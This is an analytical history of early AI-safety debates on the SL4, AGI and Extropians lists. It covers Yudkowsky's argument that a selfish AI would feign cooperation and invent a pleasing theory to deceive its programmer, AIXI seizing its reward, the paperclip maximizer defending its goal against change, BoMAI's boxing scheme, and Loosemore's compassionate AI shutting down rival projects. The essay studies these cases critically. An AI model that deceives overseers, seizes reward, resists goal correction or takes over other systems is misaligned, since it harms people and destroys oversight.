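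On the AGI list the next year, Yudkowsky summarized this view back to Goertzel as the belief that the programmers would learn about AI morality by raising a young AI, just as the AI would learn it from them, and that an informal theory was good enough to begin with. Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but said Yudkowsky still had not grasped the extent of Goertzel's uncertainty. He accepted that he might later find a systematic theory necessary, but did not yet know whether anyone could formulate one.

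### The selfish machine that behaves well

Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was relying on experience to find out whether he needed a theory, and that some mistakes produce no surprising experience until it is too late to do anything about them.

His example was a programmer who falsely believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AGI can improve itself at most linearly. The programmer therefore builds an absolutely selfish AI. The AI cooperates because it depends on the programmer for most of its information and the programmer can punish it. The programmer interprets this cooperation as the AI learning to be good, as the theory predicted.

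Beyond a certain level of intelligence, the AI realizes that, contrary to what the programmer believes, it would gain more by turning people into computing matter than by trading with them, and its intelligence is not growing linearly. It also knows about deception, because the programmer had to explain it to show why selfish agents cooperate. So it makes up a pleasing theory in which humans and AIs build an enormously wealthy economy together, and presents this as its latest thinking. It has worked out that the programmer expects it to become about as clever as Einstein at most, so it offers to design a much better antibiotic, a believable achievement at that level, if it can experiment with protein synthesis.

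Yudkowsky wrote, "A year later, the solar system is pure computronium." He thought turning the solar system into computing material would take much less than a year, but he knew Goertzel disagreed with him about how fast it would happen.

He called this a *silent catastrophic failure*. The AI appears to be learning well, and its makers are pleased with their discoveries about AI morality. Everything matches their expectations until the AI becomes superintelligent and wipes out humanity as a side effect of something else.

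The programmer in this example is wrong about what a selfish agent will do once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Even a careful inspection of the machine would not reveal this mistake, because the programmer meant to build a selfish AI and would find one. The AI is not lying at the start either, since cooperation really is its best policy then.

The argument therefore requires only a machine that behaves well because its makers have power over it, and a later time when they no longer do. Rapid self-improvement makes this change harder to notice, but a machine that improves slowly could reach the same point. The argument doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's details about antibiotics and protein synthesis.

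How much a programmer can learn from a machine's good behaviour depends on how often a selfish machine would do something suspicious. Suppose the programmer starts out thinking that a machine is equally likely to be well-meaning or selfish, and runs 300 supervised tests. If a selfish machine would do something suspicious in 1% of tests, it has only about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so a clean record lowers the probability that the machine is selfish from 50% to about 5%. If it would do so only once in 10,000 tests, the same record lowers the probability only to about 49%.

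Goertzel's approach also has some force here. A young machine might overestimate its chances, try to seize control much too early, and fail, which would be a very clear warning. The AI in Yudkowsky's example never makes this mistake, and he gave no reason to think that real ones wouldn't. His example shows that experiments can miss the problem, but it doesn't show that they usually would.

### AIXI as a test nobody could talk their way out of

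Yudkowsky was frustrated by arguments about unbuilt machines, because whenever he pointed out a flaw, the designer could say that the finished system would have a feature to handle it. His example was Hibbard, who had told him in December 2002 that his objections ignored "temporal credit assignment", the task of working out which earlier actions earned a later reward. (In May 2003 Yudkowsky made the hidden-failure argument against Hibbard's proposal.) But Hutter had defined AIXI completely, so nobody could add a feature to it halfway through an argument.

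Yudkowsky asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's training strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity, and Goertzel had not spotted this. Goertzel would only have to admit that he was not *yet* ready to create a machine beyond human level, and could keep working on Novamente. Yudkowsky said that he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

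In the demonstration, teachers would reward AIXI for being kind to people. AIXI would learn that kindness brings reward and would behave kindly for as long as that brought more reward than the alternatives, so the teachers would see the behavior they hoped for. When AIXI's chance of taking over the reward passed the threshold in the table above, it would do so.

Goertzel declined, saying that he had not thought very hard about AIXI, that he was typing at 90 words a minute between other tasks, and that he had to leave for a funding meeting in half an hour. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was a poor guide to what he and his team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better. This did not persuade Yudkowsky, who thought "I was feeling really tired that day" was one of the more likely epitaphs for the human species.

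Goertzel had a point about Novamente, because failing to see a danger in an unfamiliar formula is only modest evidence that someone would miss one in a system they had spent years building. Yudkowsky went further than this evidence allowed when he said that anyone who could not see the deadly structure in AIXI did not know how to build a safe one.

But Goertzel could not really treat AIXI as irrelevant, because he had told Rogers in November that Hutter's work was "highly significant". He had written that if intelligence means maximizing some quantity, then creating AGI is basically a problem of saving time and memory. On that view, a practical AGI is something like AIXI made to run with less time and memory, and it would still maximize its reward. His own essay also had teachers controlling a source of pleasure that the system was trying to increase. He may have had a good answer, since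 Novamente's goals were more complicated than a single number from outside, but he did not explain which of its features would stop it from taking control of the PleasureNode.

### "No significant probability of going right by accident"

Goertzel agreed that AI morality was a deep problem and that Yudkowsky had done a great job of showing this. He also agreed that a silent catastrophic failure "clearly" could happen. But he complained that Yudkowsky had never published even a rough, intuitive estimate of how likely such a failure was.

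Yudkowsky conceded this. He said nobody could prove the outcome formally, because it depends on human errors as well as on the machine, but that every mistake about AI morality he had met so far would lead to a failure of this type. He based the stronger claim, that AI morality has no significant chance of going right by accident, on a theory he had not written down and thought would take a book to explain.

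He outlined an argument that a morally good AI must contain some "critical string" of information, which can come only from existing humans or from repeating human evolution in impossible detail. He held that the string is too long to turn up by chance, and that an AI that merely avoids killing humans would need one nearly as hard to get.

The part about chance is correct. If the string has 100 bits, a random guess gets it right less than once in 10^30 tries. But Goertzel wanted people to teach the machine, which would transfer information from existing humans, as Yudkowsky's own outline allows. A hundred well-chosen yes-or-no answers can supply 100 bits. The main question is whether the answers teach the machine to care about people or only to predict what its teachers will reward, and the length of the string does not settle that.

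Without the book, Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to treat him as a distant expert, one whose conclusions rest on too many steps to explain in the time available. He wanted Goertzel to check the conclusions he could, then decide how far to trust the rest. Yudkowsky compared the usual reaction to such experts to the way a tribe treats its witch doctor, and warned against both blind belief and automatic dismissal. He added that he had not gone looking for his conclusion, since he had originally expected to find that AI was hard to get badly wrong.

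This is sensible advice about experts in general, but the conclusions Goertzel could check were about the mathematics of agents, and they were not much of a guide to how often human programmers make fatal mistakes or how often they notice in time. I think Goertzel was right to withhold agreement on the probability. He was less justified in treating the missing estimate as a reason to carry on as before, since a danger that nobody can estimate may still be large. Yudkowsky made this point when he wrote that, without a model, you cannot compute how dangerous it is not to have one.

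### Shane Legg's guess

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky made a claim about AIXI that was separate from his claim about safety. He said that a human could pass some fair, physically possible challenge that AIXI-tl could not, with success measured strictly by reward. Goertzel did not believe this.

Legg guessed that the challenge might be to show the machine a series of mathematical statements, some of them like the one in Gödel's theorem, and reward it for correctly saying which were true. If a formal system of mathematics is consistent, the statement Gödel constructed for it is true, but the system cannot prove it. Some people take this to mean that humans can see truths that machines cannot.

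Yudkowsky said he had something quite different in mind. He argued that people do not know the statement is true, because they do not know that mathematics is consistent, only that they have not found a contradiction so far. AIXI-tl could draw the same conclusion from the same experience, and if it lost reward for a wrong answer, it would look for a better rule. He expected AIXI-tl to beat humans easily at Legg's game.

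Yudkowsky's actual challenge used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A person who knew that the other player was an exact copy could reason that both would make the same choice, and so cooperate. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI-tl would treat its copy as just another part of its surroundings, miss the symmetry and betray the copy. The problem arises because Hutter's set-up places the agent outside the world it is predicting. By 2025 researchers had formalized failures of this general kind and proved that they occur, mainly in a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its inputs.

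The flaw doesn't bear on whether AIXI would be safe, because an agent without it could cooperate with its copies and still seize its reward. Goertzel described Legg as more optimistic than himself about learning from mathematical theory, and Legg soon had the chance to pursue it. Hutter writes in *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page* that he hired Legg in 2003 for a PhD, as part of an investigation of the AIXI model.

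### What later work proved about agents like AIXI

*The Problem with AIXI*, a later essay about AIXI's flaws, still credits Hutter's definition with adding "quite a bit of rigor and precision" to discussions of AGI. Hutter himself has since applied AIXI to safety. His list of publications, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, includes a November 2024 talk called "ASI Safety via AIXI", where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

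Yudkowsky's argument that AIXI would be deadly holds only if AIXI is defined with a reasonably sensible programming language. AIXI weights programs by their length, which depends on the language. This hardly matters for pure prediction, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. It matters more for acting, because an agent that avoids an action may never learn that avoiding it was a mistake. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a bad choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, a language might have a very short program in which doing anything except sitting still brings zero reward forever. If sitting still brings some reward, AIXI may sit still for its whole life instead of taking over the world, and never discover that the program was wrong.

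Whether AIXI protects itself also depends on the range of its rewards. The probabilities it gives to its possible next inputs can add up to less than 1, and *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing amount as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die. A dead agent receives no more reward, which counts as zero in the sum. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than death, but if they run from −1 to 0, none is better, and the agent has a reason to seek it. A programmer could switch from the first case to the second by subtracting 1 from every reward, which would look like a harmless change of scale. Den Otter had thought that any machine would have to protect itself, but an AIXI agent with rewards from −1 to 0 would not.

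Later theorists agreed with Yudkowsky about where AIXI ends up, given ordinary positive rewards and a sensible starting point. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) call seizing the reward "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". They say that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually degenerates into seizing the reward, citing Ring and Orseau (2011). This conclusion, which Hutter co-wrote, is much closer to Yudkowsky's than Hutter's remark about hard drugs had been.

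The same paper describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent designed to have no use for power over the outside world. It works in episodes. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give no reward. BoMAI tries to maximize its reward for the current episode only. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has already received all of that episode's rewards.

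In terms of the table above, BoMAI always has too few cycles left for a seizure to be worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues limit the agent's time so that acting on a wrong goal would not be worthwhile, instead of trying to give it the right goal.

BoMAI also has to become intelligent without dangerous experiments. In some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions, and it learns from the results. The more BoMAI expects to learn, the more likely it is to call on the mentor. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of calling on the mentor goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities it considers. Nobody could run a BoMAI that meets this condition, because it would have to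 simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

The safety result is a theorem about the long run, and it needs its own assumption because BoMAI might wrongly come to believe that events outside the room affect its reward, which would give it a reason to influence them. Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* says that the argument now depends on a "Space Requirements Assumption", roughly that accurate models with this mistake need more memory than accurate models without it. An earlier version weighted models differently, but Cohen changed the weighting after a reader pointed out that it behaved very oddly over any finite time.

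Even if BoMAI doesn't seek outside power, it may not do the task as intended. The operator is in the room and decides the reward, so BoMAI gains as much from a wrong answer that convinces the operator as from a right one. It could also flatter or threaten the operator, as Hutter had warned clever agents might. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an omniscient BoMAI would keep doing whatever task people wanted, but that is true only if the operator can tell when it has done so. BoMAI also has no incentive to affect what happens after the operator leaves and acts on its advice.

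## Would a paperclip-making machine reconsider its goal? SL4, 2003 to 2005

While Yudkowsky and Goertzel were arguing about AIXI, a simpler example of a dangerous machine was coming into use. On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that the hostile AIs he worried about would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the paperclips or present them as new. In the same thread he cited AIXI-tl as a system that would be superhumanly effective and permanently hostile without being sentient.

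That summer, Bostrom used a paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper for a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany. He wrote that a superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. The paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works but credits nobody for the paperclip example.

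The podcaster Sam Harris later asked Yudkowsky whether the paperclip example came from Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky answered, though he allowed that it "could still be Bostrom". MIRI, formerly SIAI, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 for an earlier message in which he remembered explaining the idea properly, but nobody seems to have found it.

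Yudkowsky therefore has the earliest surviving public use of the example, by a few months. That is weak evidence about who thought of it first, because Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, and the two men knew each other's work. Credit has also been uncertain in the wiki entry *paperclip maximizer*. An older version traced the example to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and an editor changed it to credit Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians.

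### A bad instruction or a goal nobody chose

People have drawn two lessons from the example. In the popular version, a factory owner tells an AI to make paperclips, and it turns the planet into paperclips. The owner never said to leave the planet alone because a human manager wouldn't need to be told. The AI is like the coffee robot but much more powerful, and the lesson is about a badly chosen instruction.

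Yudkowsky told Harris that this version distorts what he meant. In his version, the makers try to give the machine some sensible goal but fail for technical reasons, and it ends up with "a randomly rolled utility function". That function happens to give its highest score to a world full of tiny molecular shapes that look like paperclips. He thought the people at Google were not dumb enough to tell an AI to make paperclips, but he feared that nobody would know how to give a machine a particular goal and have it keep that goal.

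Yudkowsky chose paperclips because they are pointless. He recalled answering someone who thought people should not stand in the way of whatever smarter beings might create, since it would surely be worthwhile. Yudkowsky sympathized but thought this view rested on a factual mistake about what a random AI would do. Someone can be very open-minded about strange futures and still see no value in a universe of paperclips.

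Writers on AI safety now call the first kind of failure *outer misalignment*, in which people give the machine the wrong goal. In *inner misalignment*, people specify one goal but the machine's internal processes converge on another. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the LessWrong discussion site's wiki, uses "squiggle" instead of "paperclip" so readers will stop imagining a factory.

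The two failures need different remedies. If the factory owner's instruction was the problem, a better one might help, such as "make 10,000 paperclips from steel we have paid for, and then stop." Bostrom suggested more generally that the superintelligence help determine what people really intended by such requests, so that clumsy wording would do less harm. That would cover implicit constraints as well, provided the machine's goal is to carry out the request. A machine whose goal has become making molecular squiggles might work out the owner's intention perfectly and use it only to predict what the owner will do.

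The squiggle machine is not trying to do its assigned task, so strictly speaking it is not using an unintended means either. Like the selfish AI in Yudkowsky's argument with Goertzel, it might still do the task for a while if good behaviour kept its makers from interfering. Its makers would then see an obedient machine, whether the task was making paperclips or something else, and adding more limits to the instructions would not fix the problem.

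It is hard to tell which lesson Yudkowsky had in mind in 2003. His March message mentions "manufacturing", which fits a factory at least as well as a random utility function. But two years earlier he had called it "sheer gibbering stupidity" to give a machine a mathematical proof as its supergoal, so he probably did not think the main danger was somebody typing in a foolish order. His 2018 account is plausible, but it rests mostly on his memory.

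Bostrom imagined "a well-meaning team of programmers" who make a big mistake in designing the goal system, so that the machine's top goal is making paperclips. He did not say that the team had asked for paperclips, so their mistake could have been choosing the wrong goal or failing to install the right one. Readers usually take his paper to be about a bad instruction, which goes a little beyond the text.

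The random roll in Yudkowsky's version is questionable. Programmers who aim at kindness and miss may miss only slightly, and a machine that is slightly wrong about kindness sounds much less frightening than one whose goal is squiggles. According to the LessWrong entry, even seemingly small errors in a machine's values could mean losing most of what people care about. Its example is a machine whose only goal is to eliminate cancer, a good human value that the machine could satisfy by vaporizing everybody. This shows that one good value is not enough, but not that a machine with nearly all of our values, each a little off, would do anything comparable.

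### Why it would not simply change its mind

Both versions assume that the machine will keep its goal once it has acquired it. Yudkowsky later made this assumption exact in *Paperclip maximizer* by defining an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The agent need not be able to consider every possible action, but among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips.

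Changing its own goal is one of those actions. The machine doesn't take it, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. The theorem-proving machine would keep *w* at 0 for the same kind of reason.

Bostrom used this argument mainly to reassure people that a machine which starts out friendly will not deliberately get rid of its friendliness. Similarly, a true friend wants to go on caring about you and would not take a pill to stop.

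Bostrom applied this argument to a superintelligence with "a definite, declarative goal-structure", meaning that its top goal is written down explicitly and everything else follows from it. The argument need not hold for people, who have a "complicated evolved mental ecology" of drives, plans and ideals that compete with one another and depend on the state the person is in. Often nobody could say what a person's top goal is, and there may not be one.

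Bostrom thought this was a good reason to build superintelligence that way. But with an explicit structure, a mistaken top goal would be as stable as a correct one. If the programmers wrote paperclips by accident, the machine would use its full intelligence to defend that goal. Whether to follow his advice depends on how confident the programmers are that they will get the goal right at the first attempt.

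### Henson's plastic paperclips

The paperclip example had appeared on SL4 by February 2004, when Keith Henson and Yudkowsky were arguing about minds that spread across great distances. Yudkowsky said that a machine turning everything into paperclips could learn all it needed to without conflicting with distant parts of itself, because "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated".

Henson doubted that the machine's goal would stay constant. Once the machine thought about the purpose of paperclips, it might start making them from plastic instead of metal. It might then switch to report covers, which hold pages better, and eventually question the need for paper and turn to magnetic storage.

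Yudkowsky replied on 15 February, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" He then asked again, seriously, why a mind that wants only paperclips would care what they are for. He added that people who want something else should not build such a machine.

Henson was treating paperclips as an instrumental goal. They are one for people, who wanted to keep pages together and found that bent wire was a cheap way to do it. A machine whose final goal was keeping pages together, or storing information, would move from clips to covers to disks just as he described. But the machine in the example has paperclips as its final goal, so it could know the whole history of why people changed their stationery and still not make report covers.

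His first step could still happen, because the machine might well switch to plastic under Yudkowsky's later definition. Suppose a tonne of steel yields a million paperclips that last 50 years each, and a tonne of plastic yields two million that last 100 years. Steel gives 50 million paperclip-years per tonne and plastic gives 200 million, so the machine uses plastic if its definition of a paperclip includes plastic ones. It gains nothing by making report covers, however well they hold paper, because they don't count as paperclips.

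Much therefore depends on the machine's definition of a paperclip, which its makers might leave vague. If the definition covers anything with the right shape, the machine could make clips a few molecules across, too small to hold paper. The person who asked for paperclips, though not the machine, would object that these are useless, which is Henson's point about purpose.

Henson also argued that machines far apart would have different information. He imagined two friendly AIs in galaxies several million light years apart and on course to collide. Each plans to move its own galaxy out of the way and must choose a direction, but a message between them would take millions of years. If they choose badly, they will keep moving into each other's path, like two people trying to pass on a sidewalk, with terrible results for anyone nearby if the galaxies' black holes merge.

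Yudkowsky proposed that each AI store a copy of the same simple "reference mind". When they needed to coordinate, each would give its copy only the information it knew the other also had. The copies would receive identical data and produce identical plans, and each AI could then use everything it knew to carry out its own part. He admitted that this was not necessarily the best solution, since it throws information away.

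The galaxy problem is real, but it does not support Henson's larger claim. The two AIs could crash their galaxies together even if they wanted exactly the same thing, so the example shows a failure to coordinate rather than a change of goals.

Yudkowsky guessed that Henson was thinking of an algorithm "such as reinforcement on neural nets", which does not cleanly separate a machine's predictions from how it scores outcomes. In a machine with a clean separation, one part predicts how many paperclips each plan will produce, and another part counts them. Learning improves the predictions without changing how the machine counts paperclips. Without that separation, training that adds new facts about paperclips may also change what the machine tends to pursue.

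Henson answered that the databases would differ even with a clean split. That is true, but by accepting the split he missed a better reply. He could have said that nobody knew how to build a general intelligence with such a split, and that a real machine's goals might drift as it learned. This would have been a serious objection to a constant target. But nothing about such drift would favour the purposes of people who use stationery, so it would not lead the machine towards report covers.

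### Loosemore's machine that chooses its own motives

On 17 August 2005, Loosemore tried to show on SL4 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would give up a goal like making paperclips, and roughly what it would choose instead. The argument was part of a long reply to several people who had objected to an earlier message.

1. A workable AI has an intelligence and, beneath it, a separate set of motivation modules that determine what gives it pleasure. The default module is curiosity, because a machine without it "just lies in the crib and dribbles".
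2. The machine can read its own blueprint. It knows what each module does and which of its desires each one causes.
3. Being subject to a motive is different from thinking about that motive with a full understanding of how it works. Past some threshold, understanding can override a built-in module, so the original motives no longer have complete control.
4. The machine can also switch modules off and build new ones. It therefore stops asking what feels good and asks which experiences it would like to *become* pleasurable. It could make paperclips the greatest joy in creation if it chose to.
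5. The possible motives fall into two classes. Some, including making paperclips, axe-murder and complete amorality, could take over the machine so thoroughly that sooner or later it would destroy all sentient life, on purpose or by accident. Compassion for sentient beings would prevent this, because it would limit every later experiment the machine made with its motives.
6. The machine knows that sentient beings are fragile and extremely rare, while junk is everywhere. It also knows that its own thinking and feeling are products of the sentient beings who came before it. It therefore sides with them and installs compassion.

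Loosemore called the two classes "divergent" and "convergent", by analogy with infinite series. The divergent series 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit, while the convergent series 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never passes 2. In his analogy, the dangerous motives are divergent because nothing limits them.

He wrote that the outcome was not "a law of nature" and that the machine would be only "slightly inclined" to make the convergent choice. He thought the moment of choice would be the turning point in the history of the solar system, suggested calling it the Rubicon, and asked the list to help work out what the machine would think at that point.

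Loosemore described something close to the belief in benevolent superintelligence that Yudkowsky had disowned on SL4 eight months before, but more modest. It requires a machine that can look at its own motives from outside and has to choose some, but not an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover.

### The parent who regrets shouting

Brian Atkins had already objected to the third step. He asked where exactly in its software a machine would decide to override its goal, if its goal system were so simple that it wanted only to create paperclips. He answered, "It simply won't, because that isn't what it wants."

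Loosemore answered with an example from his own life. Under stress he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, and afterwards he regretted it. Given the choice, he said, he would permanently switch off whatever module in his brain produced the anger. He said this wish came from "pure self-knowledge", not from a new motivation module that had appeared in him.

Another parent might understand anger just as well but care nothing for the child and have noticed that shouting gets the dishes done. That parent would have no wish to be rid of the anger. The difference is that Loosemore loved his son and presumably wanted to be a patient father. He didn't need a new module because he had the relevant ones from the beginning.

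The example does show that a mind with several motives can come to understand one of them and get rid of it for the sake of the others. If a machine wanted paperclips and also wanted people to flourish, it might discover that the first desire was a fault in its design and remove it for the sake of the second. But Atkins had specified a machine that purely wants paperclips, so it would have no other desire that could give it a reason to remove that one.

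Loosemore replied that the "paperclip monster" was a very different kind of machine, one without self-knowledge, and that bringing it into the discussion was a red herring. But Bostrom's argument requires the machine to have some self-knowledge. It can refuse, for the sake of paperclips, to change its goal only if it can foresee what it would do after the change, so more self-knowledge would make it better at protecting the goal.

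A better defence of Loosemore's view is that perhaps no machine driven by one simple goal could ever become intelligent, because intelligence needs the richer kind of motivation he described. He said that as a cognitive scientist he had reasons to believe his design would be necessary, but in this message he assumed it. He also claimed that a violent machine that was never lucid enough to notice it could switch off its violence would not be heading for superintelligence, and would thrash around the laboratory until somebody shut it down. If he was right, the pure paperclip machine is impossible and not merely unlikely, but the message offers no evidence for such a strong conclusion.

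### Why compassion?

Even if Loosemore is right about everything up to the fourth step, and the machine understands its motives, can rewrite them, and stands back from all of them, it still has to choose. He said it would do so "with no criteria either way". A choice made without criteria can't favour compassion, even slightly. If the machine does favour compassion, something in it must cause that preference, and we still have to explain how that got there.

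The facts in the last step don't provide a criterion. Sentient beings are rare, but rarity gives a mind a reason to protect something only if it already values that thing. The smallpox virus officially survives in just two laboratories, and hardly anyone takes this as a reason to spread it. Owing your existence to something doesn't give you its aims either, as Zero Powers's example of contraception had shown.

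Curiosity is the one motive Loosemore gave the machine, so it might guide the machine's choice. A curious machine has some reason to keep people around, since they are more interesting than inanimate matter. It also has some reason to try unusual motives just to see what they are like, or to run experiments on people that no compassionate being would allow. Loosemore himself imagined the idea of trying other pleasures occurring to a machine with no morality and no compassion, "just the desire to seek new knowledge", and that desire gives the machine no reason to avoid the dangerous ones.

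Self-preservation is another possible reason for the machine to reconsider its goal, because it counts itself among the sentient beings that might disappear. But this would lead it to avoid only motives that endanger itself, and it could do that while disposing of everyone else. Loosemore distinguishes motives that might end *all* sentience from those that would not. Making paperclips would belong to the second group if the machine were immortal, even if no one else survived.

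His mathematical terms also make the choice look more neutral than it is. He called compassion convergent because it would limit the machine's later experiments with its motives. A desire for paperclips could do the same, and by Bostrom's argument it would. Once the machine had adopted that desire, it would see that any later change to its motives would mean fewer paperclips, so it would never experiment again. The two motives differ in who survives, but that difference favors compassion only if the machine already cares who survives, and the argument for compassion was supposed to show how it would come to care.

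People on SL4 may have found the last step natural because they were human. In the 2004 exchange, Yudkowsky had pointed out that humans share many tastes because they share the genes that build their brains. If somebody found a workable way to turn Toronto into Lothlórien, Tolkien's city in the trees, the plan would have wide support because human brains like trees and flowers, whether or not the citizens were related. A reader who imagines choosing between compassion and paperclips without any motives still brings tastes of this kind to the choice. The machine would have them only if someone had built them in or taught them to it.

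Loosemore's modest wording also creates a practical problem. If "slightly inclined" means a 60% chance of compassion, there is a 40% chance of motives that, by his own account, carry a severe danger of ending sentient life everywhere. Anyone who took that estimate seriously would want to settle the machine's motives before it reached the Rubicon, which was more or less Yudkowsky's programme.

Even in the favourable outcome, the machine oversteps unstated limits. Loosemore considered what would happen if other AIs made a different choice and turned out leaner and meaner. He thought this would not happen, because the first compassionate AI would shut down all its rivals until it could redesign their motives. That means taking over every competing AI project in the world, and Loosemore didn't say that the machine would ask anybody first. The takeover might be wise, but the people who had built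 the machine to satisfy its curiosity could reasonably regard it as an unintended means.

### One goal in charge, or several

The third step is also in tension with the fifth. If understanding can override any built-in module, it can override compassion, and a machine that reasoned its way out of wanting paperclips might one day reason its way back. If compassion governs all the machine's later choices, at least one motive can resist being overridden, and Atkins may ask why wanting paperclips could not be another. Loosemore could reply that the machine would reconsider compassion each time and always endorse it, but that reply depends entirely on the last step, which is the weakest.

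His premise about design is stronger than his conclusion. The machine in the paperclip example is assumed to have a single fixed goal that controls everything else, including whether the goal changes. Intelligence alone doesn't imply that design. Bostrom had restricted his argument to machines built that way, and Yudkowsky had acknowledged in 2004 that some learning algorithms don't separate knowledge from goals. A machine with competing motives that take turns, as people's do, could genuinely change its goals.

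In an invented example, a machine wants to help people for 22 hours of each day and wants paperclips for the other two. It then discovers that it can delete either desire. If it discovers this while it wants to help people, it deletes the desire for paperclips, which would otherwise waste two hours a day; if it wants paperclips at the time, it deletes the desire to help. If the discovery is equally likely at any moment, the machine has about a 92% chance of keeping the desire to help and about an 8% chance of keeping the desire for paperclips.

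Loosemore was right that the final state of such a machine is not obvious from its starting motives, because it also depends on the order of events. But whichever motive ends up dominant was there from the start. The same is true of the regretful parent, who would use the switch when he was calm. If he had the same controls while angry, he might decide that his patience was the defect.

So a machine with many motives could abandon the paperclip goal, but it could also abandon a good one. Loosemore's machine, unlike Bostrom's, might not keep the goal it was given. Which machine is safer depends on whether the programmers are more likely to make a mistake at the start or to see a good design decay later. Perhaps neither machine would care about people unless something had given it a reason to, a possibility philosophers now discuss as the orthogonality thesis.

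It is unclear whether either picture fits the systems people build today. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay circulated on a Google discussion group, argues that a modern "system" may be dozens of models that start on demand, do a brief task and stop, with no single lasting entity, and that developers select for useful results rather than for a system's own persistence. If so, there may be no one machine that holds a goal for years and defends it. This somewhat weakens Bostrom's argument about lasting goals, but a short-lived agent can still take a forbidden shortcut while it runs, since doing so doesn't depend on the goal lasting.

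Loosemore developed his view further in later papers. By August 2006, his disagreement with Yudkowsky on SL4 had moved on to human reasoning, and they were arguing about a well-known psychology experiment involving Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most people say that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although the first can't be more probable than the second. Loosemore argued that in ordinary conversation people would take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, so their answer would be a sensible response to what the question implied.

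Yudkowsky replied on 25 August that this was an old explanation, "disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday". The next day Loosemore again posted his side of the argument to the list, in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), which had reached its ninth part.

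## Bill Hibbard, Eliezer Yudkowsky and machines trained on human happiness, 2003 to 2006

Loosemore expected a machine to choose compassion once it understood its own motives, but Hibbard did not want to leave that choice to the machine. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in the periodical *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that builders give intelligent machines an inborn love for all humans and explained how machine learning might supply it.

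He had considered rules and rejected them. Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm people, but Hibbard thought all laws were ambiguous and took judgement to apply. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Such a lawyer uses unintended means, keeping to the words of a law while breaking a limit that the words left out. Hibbard's alternative was to shape what the machine wants:

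1. People train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language.
2. Builders fix the finished recognizer into a more intelligent machine as its basic emotion. The machine gets positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy.
3. The intelligent machine also learns to predict people's future happiness, and these predictions count towards its reward.

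Hibbard found some loopholes in this scheme himself. A machine that maximized average happiness might let unhappy people die. For example, if nine people rate their happiness at 8 out of 10 and a tenth rates it at 2, the average is 7.4, and the tenth person's death raises it to 8. In a later paper he suggested that the machine keep counting the dead as maximally unhappy. The tenth person's death would then count as a 0 and lower the average to 7.2. He also warned against giving machines any interests of their own, even a wish for human company, since people might want to be left alone.

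These repairs are sensible, but they address only the loopholes Hibbard had already noticed.

### Who would choose the values, and who could install them

In his critique of 9 May 2003, sent to both SL4 and the AGI list, Hibbard expected corporations and governments to control the most powerful machines because these would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's desktop. He also complained that SIAI's published guidelines for Friendly AI used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a company could define them to suit itself.

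Hibbard's other complaint was about which values would guide a machine's learning before it became superintelligent. *Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendliness partly by what human minds have in common. A machine could work that out only after getting to know most of humanity very well, which would require superintelligence. The book left the choice of values before that point to the programmers.

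Yudkowsky replied the next day that the theory was "confessedly incomplete" and that he was working on it, but he conceded nothing on politics. "There is nothing to fight over," he wrote, because anyone who knew how to give a machine a chosen set of values could also give it a fair set. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered this would use it for something as "small and mean" as profit or military power. Anyone who had not mastered it, he argued, would be committing suicide, since the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said".

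The warning about incompetence is sound if installing values is that difficult. A company that tried and failed to build a greedy machine might get one that served nobody, including the company. But Yudkowsky gave no good reason why skill should make people generous. He had already stopped relying on the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover the right morality, yet he was assuming something similar about sufficiently skilled programmers.

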